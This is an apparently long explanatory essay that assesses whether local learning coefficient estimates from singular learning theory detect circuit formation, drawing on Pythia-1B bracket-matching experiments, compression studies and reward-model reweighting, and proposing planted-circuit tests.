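The task uses strings of correctly nested brackets, with up to four kinds of bracket and up to 16 levels of nesting. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. A simple algorithm solves this with a stack, a list that grows when a bracket opens and loses its last item when one closes. After "( [ ] {", for example, the stack holds "(" and "{", so the next closing bracket must be "}". Because researchers know the contents of the stack at every position, they can check exactly whether the network represents and uses them.

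Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, which makes 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints, from the untrained network to step 143,000. Ji and colleagues used six of them to choose settings and the other 148 for their statistics.

The model has only partly learned the task. At the end of training, its top prediction is the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors (77%) are opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations too. Among only the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

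### A circuit found by intervention

Ji and colleagues looked for candidate components by setting each component's output to zero in turn. They also started with an ablated network and restored components one at a time until it recovered 80% of its usual preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. They then used attention patterns, path patching and other tests to assign each of 26 components a role in one of five stages. The table counts layers from zero.

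| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | the MLP and all eight heads in layer 0 |
| Update the stack | the MLPs in layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read the required bracket type | five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn the type into a closing bracket | the MLP in layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 |

The best evidence for the circuit comes from removing the information it is supposed to carry. Ji and colleagues found 24 directions in the network's activity that encode the stack. When they removed these directions from the outputs of the eight components that update the stack, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

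The circuit is still less complete than those in the toy models. When the researchers kept only the variables they had named, the network retained 76.3% of its preference for the correct bracket, so about a quarter remained unexplained. The heads' roles also changed during training. On a version of the task with two kinds of bracket, one head in layer 7 helped at step 1,000, another at step 3,000 and a third at the end. By then, removing either of the first two slightly improved the score. The comparison with the landscape uses the same 26 components at every checkpoint, so the list can't match the circuit exactly throughout training.

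### Keeping the predictions intact

An LLC estimate should describe weights close to the trained ones, but standard SGLD chains moved away from them almost at once. After 160 steps of size 0.00001, the sampler's noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, roughly three times the typical size of a weight in the components Ji and colleagues tested. They tried two step sizes and two inverse temperatures, and no chain ended with the model's predictions intact. At least 21 of the 24 estimates at each setting were negative.

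Increasing the localization strength doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the weights from moving more than about a twentieth of their typical size requires a strength of about 700,000, at which the loss has almost no influence on the samples.

Chains that leave the neighborhood can also produce a convincing but misleading curve. In a sweep with a much weaker pull, the chains raised the final model's loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6. Once sampling has damaged the model this much, the loss at the draws depends little on the starting checkpoint. The estimate subtracts the checkpoint's own loss from that roughly constant value, so it rises whenever the model improves. Across all 154 checkpoints, the whole-model estimate correlated at 0.99 with the improvement in loss. The effect was strongest early in training, when a researcher would be looking for circuits to form.

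Ji and colleagues therefore define an explicit region in which the model still makes nearly the same predictions. A change of weights counts as inside the region only if it passes these tests at full, half and quarter size:

- The average divergence from the checkpoint's predictions is at most 0.02 nats, the unit of information that uses natural logarithms.
- The ordinary loss changes by at most 0.1 nats.
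- Accuracy changes by at most two percentage points.

No group of weights may move by more than half its typical size either. The researchers draw random changes directly instead of running a chain, with a radius r measured in units of typical weight size. At r = 0.025, almost every draw is inside the region. At r = 0.2, only 52% of component-checkpoint combinations have all their draws inside it.

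### Separating curvature from the rest

Each random change is paired with its opposite, so terms with odd powers of r cancel. The average excess loss is then

A r² + B r⁴ + smaller terms

Here A is half the Fisher trace (the sum of the curvatures), and B is the quartic coefficient, which describes how the loss departs from a quadratic bowl. Measuring the average at two radii isolates B, because subtracting four times the average at r/2 from the average at r removes the quadratic term and leaves ¾Br⁴.

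For the MLP in layer 2 of the finished model, A is 0.506 and B is 1.215. At r = 0.1, the quadratic term is 0.00506 and the quartic term is 0.00012, which is 2.4% of the quadratic term. At r = 0.0125, the quartic term is 0.04% of the quadratic term. The share beyond curvature therefore shrinks as the draws move closer to the checkpoint.

The quadratic part of the LLC estimate depends only on the curvatures and on t, the inverse temperature multiplied by r². Ji and colleagues estimated the distribution of curvatures for all 144 components at every checkpoint, so they could calculate this part at any t without sampling. At t = 1,000,000, it is mostly a count of constrained directions. They call this value the large-temperature count, although "large" describes the inverse temperature.

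By their median ratio, a head with A = 0.05 would have a count of about 2,000. If the data firmly constrained all of its 2.1 million weights, the count would be just over a million. But 2,000 isn't the head's LLC, because raising t another hundredfold would multiply a typical component's count by about 56.

The quartic part contributes almost nothing at these small radii. For 33 components at 28 checkpoints, the median correction was 0.032% of the estimate at t = 10,000 and r = 0.0125, and the correction was below 0.33% in nine cases out of ten. Extrapolating to t = 1,000,000 gave a correction of 0.19%.

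### Ranking components in the finished model

At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by LLC estimate gave much the same order as ranking them by ablation effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.51 among the heads alone and 0.80 among the MLPs, so the agreement doesn't come only from MLPs being larger than heads. The LLC estimates used a properly checked sampler instead of SGLD, and the same strings were used for the estimates and the ablations.

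This only partly supports claim (d), that the LLC can locate a circuit. An estimate can match the order of ablation effects across all 144 components without separating the 26 circuit components from the rest. The result also provides little evidence about the LLC as distinct from curvature, because the sampler ran at t = 10, where the estimate is nearly proportional to the Fisher trace. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997.

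On ordinary text containing brackets, the correlation with ablation fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and among heads it was slightly negative. This may be because the ordinary text had only 177 scored brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, or because Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on natural text. However, removing the stack directions lowered accuracy on the ordinary text from 83.6% to 58.2%, so the model was using at least some of the same information.

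The natural-text estimate also had little to do with choosing between brackets. Nearly all of it reflected how the weights affected other predictions, such as whether a bracket would close at all. When the researchers measured divergence over only the four possible closing brackets instead of the whole vocabulary, the typical estimate in a panel of 18 components fell by a factor of about 1,700 on natural text but only by about a third on synthetic strings.

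The choice of units also matters. The main analysis measures changes relative to the typical size of the weights in each group. When Ji and colleagues used the same absolute spread for every weight, the correlation with ablation rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on synthetic strings and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text. This version also changed the overall scale of the draws, so it doesn't show that absolute units are better, only that the original correlations aren't fixed properties of the model.

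### Changes during training

For the timing test, Ji and colleagues compared changes between adjacent checkpoints, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. For every measure except the Fisher trace, they also controlled for the trace. The table shows the median rank correlation between changes in each measure and changes in ablation effect.

| Measure | All components | Circuit | Outside the circuit | Against the model-wide trend |
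|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count at t = 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The last column pairs each component's measure with the median ablation effect of all the components. The Fisher trace matches this median almost as well as it matches the component's own effect, so much of the 0.51 comes from a trend shared across the model. Still, a component's own effect was a better match than other components' effects in 82% of cases. A change in one component's trace would be only weak evidence that this particular component had taken on a new role.

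Gain Fisher is much more specific. It measures how quickly the predictions change when a component's output gets slightly stronger or weaker. Ablation sets that same output to zero, so gain Fisher amounts to a very small ablation, and its close agreement with full ablation is only a weak test of singular learning theory.

The Fisher trace also moved in an unexpected direction, falling in every component by a median factor of 9.4 before rising late in training. Meanwhile, information about the most recent open bracket was forming. On the task with two kinds of bracket, a simple probe explained 3% of the variation in the distance to that bracket at the start and 56% by step 2,000. Most of the traces in the main panel had fallen by then, so someone waiting for them to rise would have missed this change.

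The direction of a curve can depend on the units. When Ji and colleagues used the final weights to set the units, A for a circuit head in layer 14 fell from 0.048 to 0.018 by step 2,000 and ended at 0.050. When they used the weights at each checkpoint instead, A rose from 0.001 to 0.050. They prefer the fixed units because a given displacement then corresponds to the same change in weights throughout training.

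A component's trace can also change because other components change. To measure this effect, the researchers built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from the next. In a typical component, changes in the earlier layers accounted for all of the late rise, while changes in its own weights would have lowered the trace. A head's refined LLC could likewise rise because its input has changed, even if the head has barely changed.

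### Stronger effects without more constraints

Among circuit components, the count added almost nothing to what the Fisher trace already explained. Ji and colleagues suggest that these components became more important by having stronger effects along already constrained directions.

In the simplest case, a model has one weight w, trained to 1, and outputs s times w. With unit noise, the excess loss is ½s²(w − 1)², so ablating the weight by setting it to zero raises the loss by ½s². If s grows from 1 to 3, this increase grows from 0.5 to 4.5, but the LLC remains 1/2 because the data constrain one direction in both cases.

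The same distinction applies to a component with many weights. Suppose it starts with ten constrained directions, and its Fisher trace then grows ninefold in one of two ways.

| Component | Fisher trace | Count at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten directions with curvature 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Ten directions with curvature 9 | 90 | 5 |
| Ninety directions with curvature 1 | 90 | 45 |

Pythia-1B's directions don't divide so neatly into constrained and free. The count depends on each curvature multiplied by t, so multiplying every curvature by nine has the same effect as multiplying t by nine. At the growth rate Ji and colleagues measured, either change would raise the count by a factor of about 3.7. Their explanation therefore requires the growth in curvature to be concentrated in the steepest directions. The correlations are compatible with this, but a direct test would track the steep and shallow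 directions separately as a component becomes more important.

If the explanation is right, it is a problem for claim (a), that the LLC changes when a circuit forms. A circuit that forms by strengthening existing connections could change the model's behavior considerably without changing the LLCs of the circuit's components. The LLC would be more sensitive to circuits that bring idle weights into use.

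### Eight heads that share a job

At step 32,000, the eight heads in layer 0 could largely replace one another. Removing all eight lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the drops from removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, removing all eight lowered the preference by 1.56 and the separate drops added up to 1.33, so most of the redundancy had gone.

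The sum of the heads' Fisher traces does not capture their joint role. Changes in this sum had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of ablating each head separately, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of ablating all eight together. Separate ablations also miss the joint role, so this limitation is not specific to the geometry.

Ji and colleagues also estimated one LLC for all eight heads together. It was 3.90 in the finished model, 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates. They had predicted a shortfall because the joint estimate should count directions constrained by more than one head only once. But the shortfall was only about 2% at step 32,000, when the heads were far more redundant, so it doesn't work as a measure of redundancy.

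Curvature can miss backups. Suppose, for example, that a network computes a + b − ab, with a and b both trained to 1. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. The squared error is (a − 1)²(b − 1)², which has the same form as the earlier example u²v², so it has no curvature at a = b = 1 but a joint LLC of 1/2. In principle, the LLC can therefore detect this kind of redundancy where the Fisher trace can't, but only if the estimate captures the terms beyond curvature.

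One result goes beyond curvature. For 43 pairs of circuit components, the researchers measured how much the effect of scaling one component's output depends on scaling the other's. Over training, this local measure tracked the part of the joint ablation effect that the separate effects and a simpler linear model could not explain. The link was weak but repeated across three new sets of strings, with median correlations between 0.14 and 0.16, compared with about 0.05 for matched control pairs. However, 28 of the 43 pairs consist of two layer-0 heads, so much of the evidence comes from one group.

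### If the estimate is nearly all curvature

The LLC's main theoretical advantage over simpler measures is that it accounts for directions in which the loss is flatter than a quadratic. In Pythia-1B, this made almost no difference to an estimate confined to the region of preserved predictions. Practically the same number could have been calculated from the Fisher matrix, without a sampler. The study therefore supports a link between curvature and causal effect, but offers little support for the part of singular learning theory that goes beyond curvature.

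The network could still be degenerate. Lau and colleagues call a model singular if its Fisher matrix has directions of zero curvature at some weight settings, and such directions count as degeneracy even when the rest of the loss is exactly quadratic. A head with two million weights and a count of 2,000 looks degenerate. But the measured curvatures decrease smoothly to very small values, so we can't tell from the data which directions are completely flat and which are only very shallow.

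A defender of the theory can also point out that the LLC is a limit at infinite inverse temperature, which no experiment reaches. Consider the loss u² + v⁴, whose LLC is 3/4, with v contributing a third of it. With a radius of 0.01, the two weights would add the following to the estimate:

| t | Added by u | Added by v | Share from v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.0003 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 33% |

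A tiny quartic correction at moderate settings therefore doesn't rule out a large one in the limit. In Pythia-1B, the correction grew faster with t than the count did. But if the flatter directions matter only at settings nobody can use, they can't explain the changes researchers see in practical estimates of this kind.

Keeping the draws in the small region also makes the estimate depend mostly on curvature, because the quadratic term dominates close to the checkpoint unless the curvature is zero. When Ji and colleagues sampled at r = 0.4 with a moderate temperature, the estimate for the MLP in layer 2 at step 2,000 was 44% above its quadratic part. But those draws had left the region, so the excess describes a model whose predictions had already changed.

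The task is another reason for doubt, because Pythia-1B learned brackets gradually and incompletely, without an abrupt transition like those in grokking or the formation of induction heads. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain the results, since repeating the Fisher measurements on new strings gave nearly identical curves for 33 components. But the results come from one training run, so they don't show whether another model would develop in the same way.

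### An older objection to the singular limit

Nobody appears to have published a response to the study yet, but Vaintrob had already raised a related objection. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that the theory's predictions require a clear gap between large and small effects, and that realistic networks often lack one. His example is factoring a weight matrix whose singular values shrink gradually, where treating the small values as zero gives the wrong free energy, however much data there is. The curvatures in Pythia-1B also span a smooth range, which creates the same kind of obstacle.

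Vaintrob adds that a small change to the loss can remove an exact singularity. The loss u⁴ has an LLC of 1/4, for example, but adding 0.0001u² changes it to 1/2. The added term dominates only where the loss is below about 0.00000001, so an estimate at any ordinary temperature would still be close to 1/4. Such an estimate describes the shape of the valley at a useful scale, rather than at the scale of the true LLC, which no dataset can reach.

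*Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* develops the argument with a network of 128 tanh units that learns to output zero. The loss has no curvature at zero weights, so a theory based on curvature alone fails completely. But the estimate doesn't settle at the LLC. In a sampling experiment, it kept growing roughly as the square of log n, because finer features of the output matter as the amount of data increases. Watanabe and a commenter corrected the post's LLC for this network. The post's author accepted the correction but maintained that the limit is out of reach at realistic data sizes.

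Neither post rejects the measurements themselves. Vaintrob considers LLC estimates and susceptibilities useful thermodynamic quantities, meaning averages that describe how much weight space is available at a given tolerance. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) notes that with finite data, a Bayesian posterior covers a whole region of weight space even if the loss has no singularities. On this view, it matters less that the estimate in Pythia-1B was nearly all curvature, because a Bayesian learner's behavior with n examples depends on the volume at a tolerance of about 1/n, whatever shape produces it. Researchers would then have to report the temperature and radius as part of the result, since a different choice would measure a different volume.

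## Judging readings from models with no known circuits

Most of the tests so far compared a measurement with a mechanism that researchers had worked out separately. The hope is to use the LLC where nobody has done that work, by following it through the training of a large model and inferring that something has formed inside. An argument from small networks to that use needs four premises:

1. The estimator stays accurate enough to put the checkpoints of a much larger model in the right order.
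2. Circuits form far enough apart in time to leave separate marks on the curve.
3. Those marks are larger than the drift from everything else that changes during training.
4. If a reading is wrong, somebody will find out.

If any of these fails, success on toy models gives little reason to trust a reading from a frontier model.

### Compression in models of up to 6.9 billion weights

The largest models for which Ji and colleagues list LLC estimates are Pythia models. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and compared it with how far they could compress each checkpoint.

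Their main method was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. With 16 values, a weight takes 4 bits to store. For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A high LLC should make compression harder, because the low-loss region is small and rounding to a coarse grid is likely to leave it. If d is the number of weights and ε the tolerated rise in loss, their argument gives

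bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

Over a wide range of checkpoints, the required number of values rose linearly with the LLC estimate. The fit, which excluded some checkpoints, explained about 98% of the variation.

But the formula doesn't explain that line. At a tolerance of 0.5 the logarithm is 1, and the LLC estimates are only in the hundreds. An LLC of 500 in the largest model would therefore imply less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, while a usable language model needs several bits per weight. Either the estimates are far too low, or a constant that the formula omits accounts for nearly all the bits. The first is plausible because Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic.

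The line could also come from a trend that compressibility and the LLC estimate share over training. In the models above 70 million weights, the LLC estimate rose smoothly through training, and compressibility plotted against the training step gives much the same curve as compressibility plotted against the LLC. Urdshals and colleagues don't compare changes between neighboring checkpoints. Other kinds of compression matched the LLC estimate less closely. When they replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, the largest model stopped getting harder to compress late in training while its LLC estimate kept rising. The results of removing random attention heads were too irregular to compare.

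Urdshals and colleagues describe compressibility as an independent check on LLC estimates at this scale. It is a reasonable check on the sampler, since rounding the weights doesn't use SGLD. But rounding the weights and sampling near them both measure how much the loss rises when the weights move, so their agreement can't show that either measurement responds to a circuit.

The sampling settings leave some doubt about the first premise too. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, t is only 0.1, so a rise in the estimate could come from steeper directions instead of more constrained ones. Urdshals and colleagues also don't report whether sampling ruined the model's predictions, as it did in Ji and colleagues' SGLD chains on Pythia-1B. The estimates probably order distant checkpoints correctly, but there is no comparable evidence for neighboring checkpoints, which matter most for determining when a circuit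 formed.

### Steering a reward model with nine billion weights

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to reduce a nine-billion-weight reward model's preference for long, heavily formatted answers, a common bias in reward models. The RM-Bench benchmark tests for this bias by pairing right and wrong answers written in various styles. The right answer is longer or more formatted in Easy pairs, the wrong answer is longer or more formatted in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs.

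They used the method from Wang and Murfet's induction-head experiment, but measured susceptibilities for the expected loss on each kind of pair instead of for attention heads. This gave a reweighting of the training examples that should raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones. They then retrained the model from five seeds.

| Accuracy | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
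| Easy pairs | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal pairs | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard pairs | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RewardBench 2, another benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gain on Hard pairs was 36 points for chat and almost nothing for code. Still, retraining directly tests the prediction that this reweighting reduces the bias. The study also has a comparison that the induction-head experiment lacked. When Wang and colleagues reweighted by answer length alone, the model became more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones and lost much more on RewardBench 2, so the susceptibilities evidently reflected more than length. RewardBench 2 is not a fully independent test, because they consulted it when choosing the target.

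They also found the source of a side effect, a 44-point fall in accuracy on Easy pairs about harmless requests that sound alarming. The reweighting had sharply reduced the influence of 2,112 training examples in which a full answer beats a short refusal. When they set those weights back to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank to 13 points.

These results don't test a circuit reading. Wang and colleagues measured how benchmark losses responded, reported no LLC values and did not look for the components behind the bias. Their weights also worked on models whose susceptibilities nobody had measured, adding 13.6 points on Hard pairs in a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. They take this as a sign that the weights capture something about the data itself. This transfer saves computation but makes the weights less informative about what is inside any one model. The gain was only 2.8 points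 in a model from another family, so the weights may partly reflect features that related models share.

The theory also covers only small changes to the data, and this one was large. About 5% of the examples received negative weights, and for these Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They describe the success of such a large change as an empirical finding that the theory does not guarantee.

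### Many circuits at once

A toy model may learn one or two things that researchers care about, while a frontier model learns a great many. Suppose every circuit takes 5% of training to form and starts at a random time. With three circuits, nothing is forming for about 86% of the run, so each circuit can leave a visible step in the LLC. With 100 circuits, some circuit is forming for all but 0.6% of the run, and about five are forming at any moment, so the steps would blur into a slope.

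The smooth curves of the larger Pythia models are what we would expect in that case, but we would also see them if circuits hardly affected the LLC, so we can't tell from them which is true. Urdshals and colleagues also started at step 2,000, which leaves out anything that formed earlier.

Refined LLCs reduce the overlap by tracking one component at a time, but this takes more compute. A single whole-model estimate for the largest Pythia model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU and, at the reported settings, processed about 26 million tokens. If the same number of draws were enough for a frontier model, whole-model estimates at 1,000 checkpoints would add less than 1% to the compute for a training run on 10 trillion tokens. Separate estimates for 1,000 attention heads at each of those checkpoints would take more than twice as much compute as the training.

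### Changing data and reinforcement learning

The third premise is harder to meet at scale because developers may change the data mixture, the learning rate and the objective during training. The LLC is defined for a particular loss and data distribution, so changing the data can change the LLC even when the weights stay the same. Even in the toy model of superposition, one informal control drifted more without superposition than with it.

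Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn reward, changes the loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the theory by replacing the loss with regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best achievable reward. It predicts that training moves in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. If that holds for large models, the LLC could be useful during reinforcement learning too. But the LLCs for regret and for text prediction are measured on different landscapes, so a jump at the switch between them is not evidence of a new circuit. Urdshals and colleagues say their framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

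One partial remedy is to measure every checkpoint on the same fixed prompts with Ji and colleagues' loss, which makes each checkpoint a minimum even in the middle of training. But the prompts have to exercise the circuit, and researchers can't confidently choose prompts for a capability they don't suspect the model has.

### Errors without an answer key

Ji and colleagues recognized a misleading LLC curve in Pythia-1B because they checked whether sampling had preserved the model's predictions. Someone measuring a frontier model without such a check could mistake a similar curve for a discovery, and would have no known circuit to test it against.

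Few circuits are known in the largest models because reverse engineering them is hard. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks because this has proved difficult (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now prioritizes research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

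Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from what it writes. This strengthens the case for tools that measure the model's internals, but it doesn't make any particular tool more accurate.

Outside researchers can't easily run the missing checks, because tracking the LLC requires suitable data and the weights of many checkpoints. Companies seldom release a full series of checkpoints for their best models.

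### The case for extrapolating and the case against

Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, who worked on much of the LLC research at Timaeus, co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. The founders' announcement presents singular learning theory as one of several bets, any of which could fail. They want principled reasons to expect that good behavior in controlled tests will carry over to situations that are hard to control. They think a better theory of learning could provide some of those reasons, and that AI companies' largely reactive methods give little insight into when those methods will fail.

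They claim only that the theory itself might show when to intervene in training, which they call "the knobs", but not what behavior to aim for. They also concede that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale.

A researcher could use such a control without identifying any circuit. Changes in the measurement would only need to coincide with times when training is easy to influence, and retraining can test directly whether they do. As a small example, Lee and colleagues found that extra weight on induction patterns had more effect as the circuit began to form.

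The critics doubt that the theory applies to real networks. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argues that it does not explain why neural networks generalize. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested in a comment that a table comparing "what we want" with "what SLT currently says" would make the gap less surprising, and he regards some of Skalse's proposed alternatives as part of the same theory. Vaintrob objects in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that networks have so many weights that, with finite data, the theory's approximation could be wrong by an amount exponential in something like the number of weights.

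These objections affect how far test results can be extrapolated. A few tests on small networks might be enough to show that the estimator works if the theory were reliable at every scale. Otherwise, only the record of past tests supports a reading, and researchers have to extend that record to each new size and kind of training. The Pythia-1B results favor the second view, since the part of the theory that goes beyond curvature contributed almost nothing there.

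### What each kind of evidence supports

How much a researcher may claim about a model with no known circuits depends on what accompanies the LLC change.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The LLC estimate changes | The measured landscape changed between these checkpoints, at these settings | Whether the true LLC changed, and whether a circuit formed |
| The estimate changes as a behavior appears | The two may have a common cause | Which components are involved |
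| The LLC picks out components, and intervening on them changes the behavior as predicted | These components help produce the behavior | How they do it, and whether others could take over |

A change in the LLC is weak evidence on its own that an important circuit has formed, because most intervals between checkpoints may pass without one forming. Suppose important circuits form in 10 of a run's 200 intervals. If the LLC changes noticeably in 8 of those 10 and in 10% of the others, only 8 of the 27 changes coincide with an important circuit forming. If it changes in just 1% of the others, about four in five of the changes do. Nobody has measured how often the LLC changes in a large model when no important circuit forms.

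A flat LLC curve is not evidence that no dangerous capability has formed. Changes in different circuits can cancel out, and results from Pythia-1B suggest that a circuit can become more important without changing the LLC, by strengthening directions that the data already constrain.

A change in the model's behavior that coincides with an LLC change helps support a reading, provided the researcher chose the behavior before seeing the LLC change. The LLC also has to add information that the behavioral test doesn't give. If a benchmark already shows when the model learned to write working code, an LLC change at the same step adds little.

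Interventions provide the strongest evidence, but they have to test the claim. Ablating components picked out using the LLC should change the behavior more than ablating similar components chosen at random. Changing the data and retraining, as Wang and colleagues did, shows that certain examples affect a behavior, but it doesn't identify the components that produce it.

### Planted circuits and hidden controls

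The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project lists as an open question which large-scale variables distinguish outcomes of training, such as memorizing and generalizing. It names the training loss and the LLC as candidates. Researchers could test the LLC in this role without first reverse engineering a frontier model.

One approach is to plant a circuit by mixing a made-up task into a language model's ordinary training text from a chosen step onward. Modular addition in invented symbols would be a suitable task, because restricted and excluded loss could help date the circuit's formation. Control runs would receive the same symbols from the same step, but with a new random answer each time, so there would be no rule to learn. The data would change in nearly the same way in both groups, but only the runs with the real task could develop the circuit. Planting several tasks at ever shorter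 intervals would show how close together circuits can form before their effects on the LLC can no longer be told apart. Planted circuits are probably tidier than natural ones, so a failure to detect them would be more informative than a success.

A second approach is to register predictions in advance. Before analyzing a new training run, researchers would publish the sampler settings, the rule for what counts as a change, and the behavior or components they expect the change to involve. For example, they might use early LLC curves to name 10 attention heads out of 1,000 that will later take part in a certain computation. If 20 heads do take part, picking 10 at random would include at least three of them less than once in 1,000 attempts. Researchers should also make the same forecast from the Fisher trace and from ablation, to see whether the LLC adds any information.

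Both designs become stronger if the people running the sampler don't know which checkpoints contain a circuit. A second team could give them unlabeled sets of checkpoints from runs with and without the planted task. It could also include exact copies of some checkpoints, and copies with rescaled weights that compute the same function. The true LLC is the same for a checkpoint and its copies, so any reported change between them is a false alarm. If 30 of these controls produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 controls with no false alarms.
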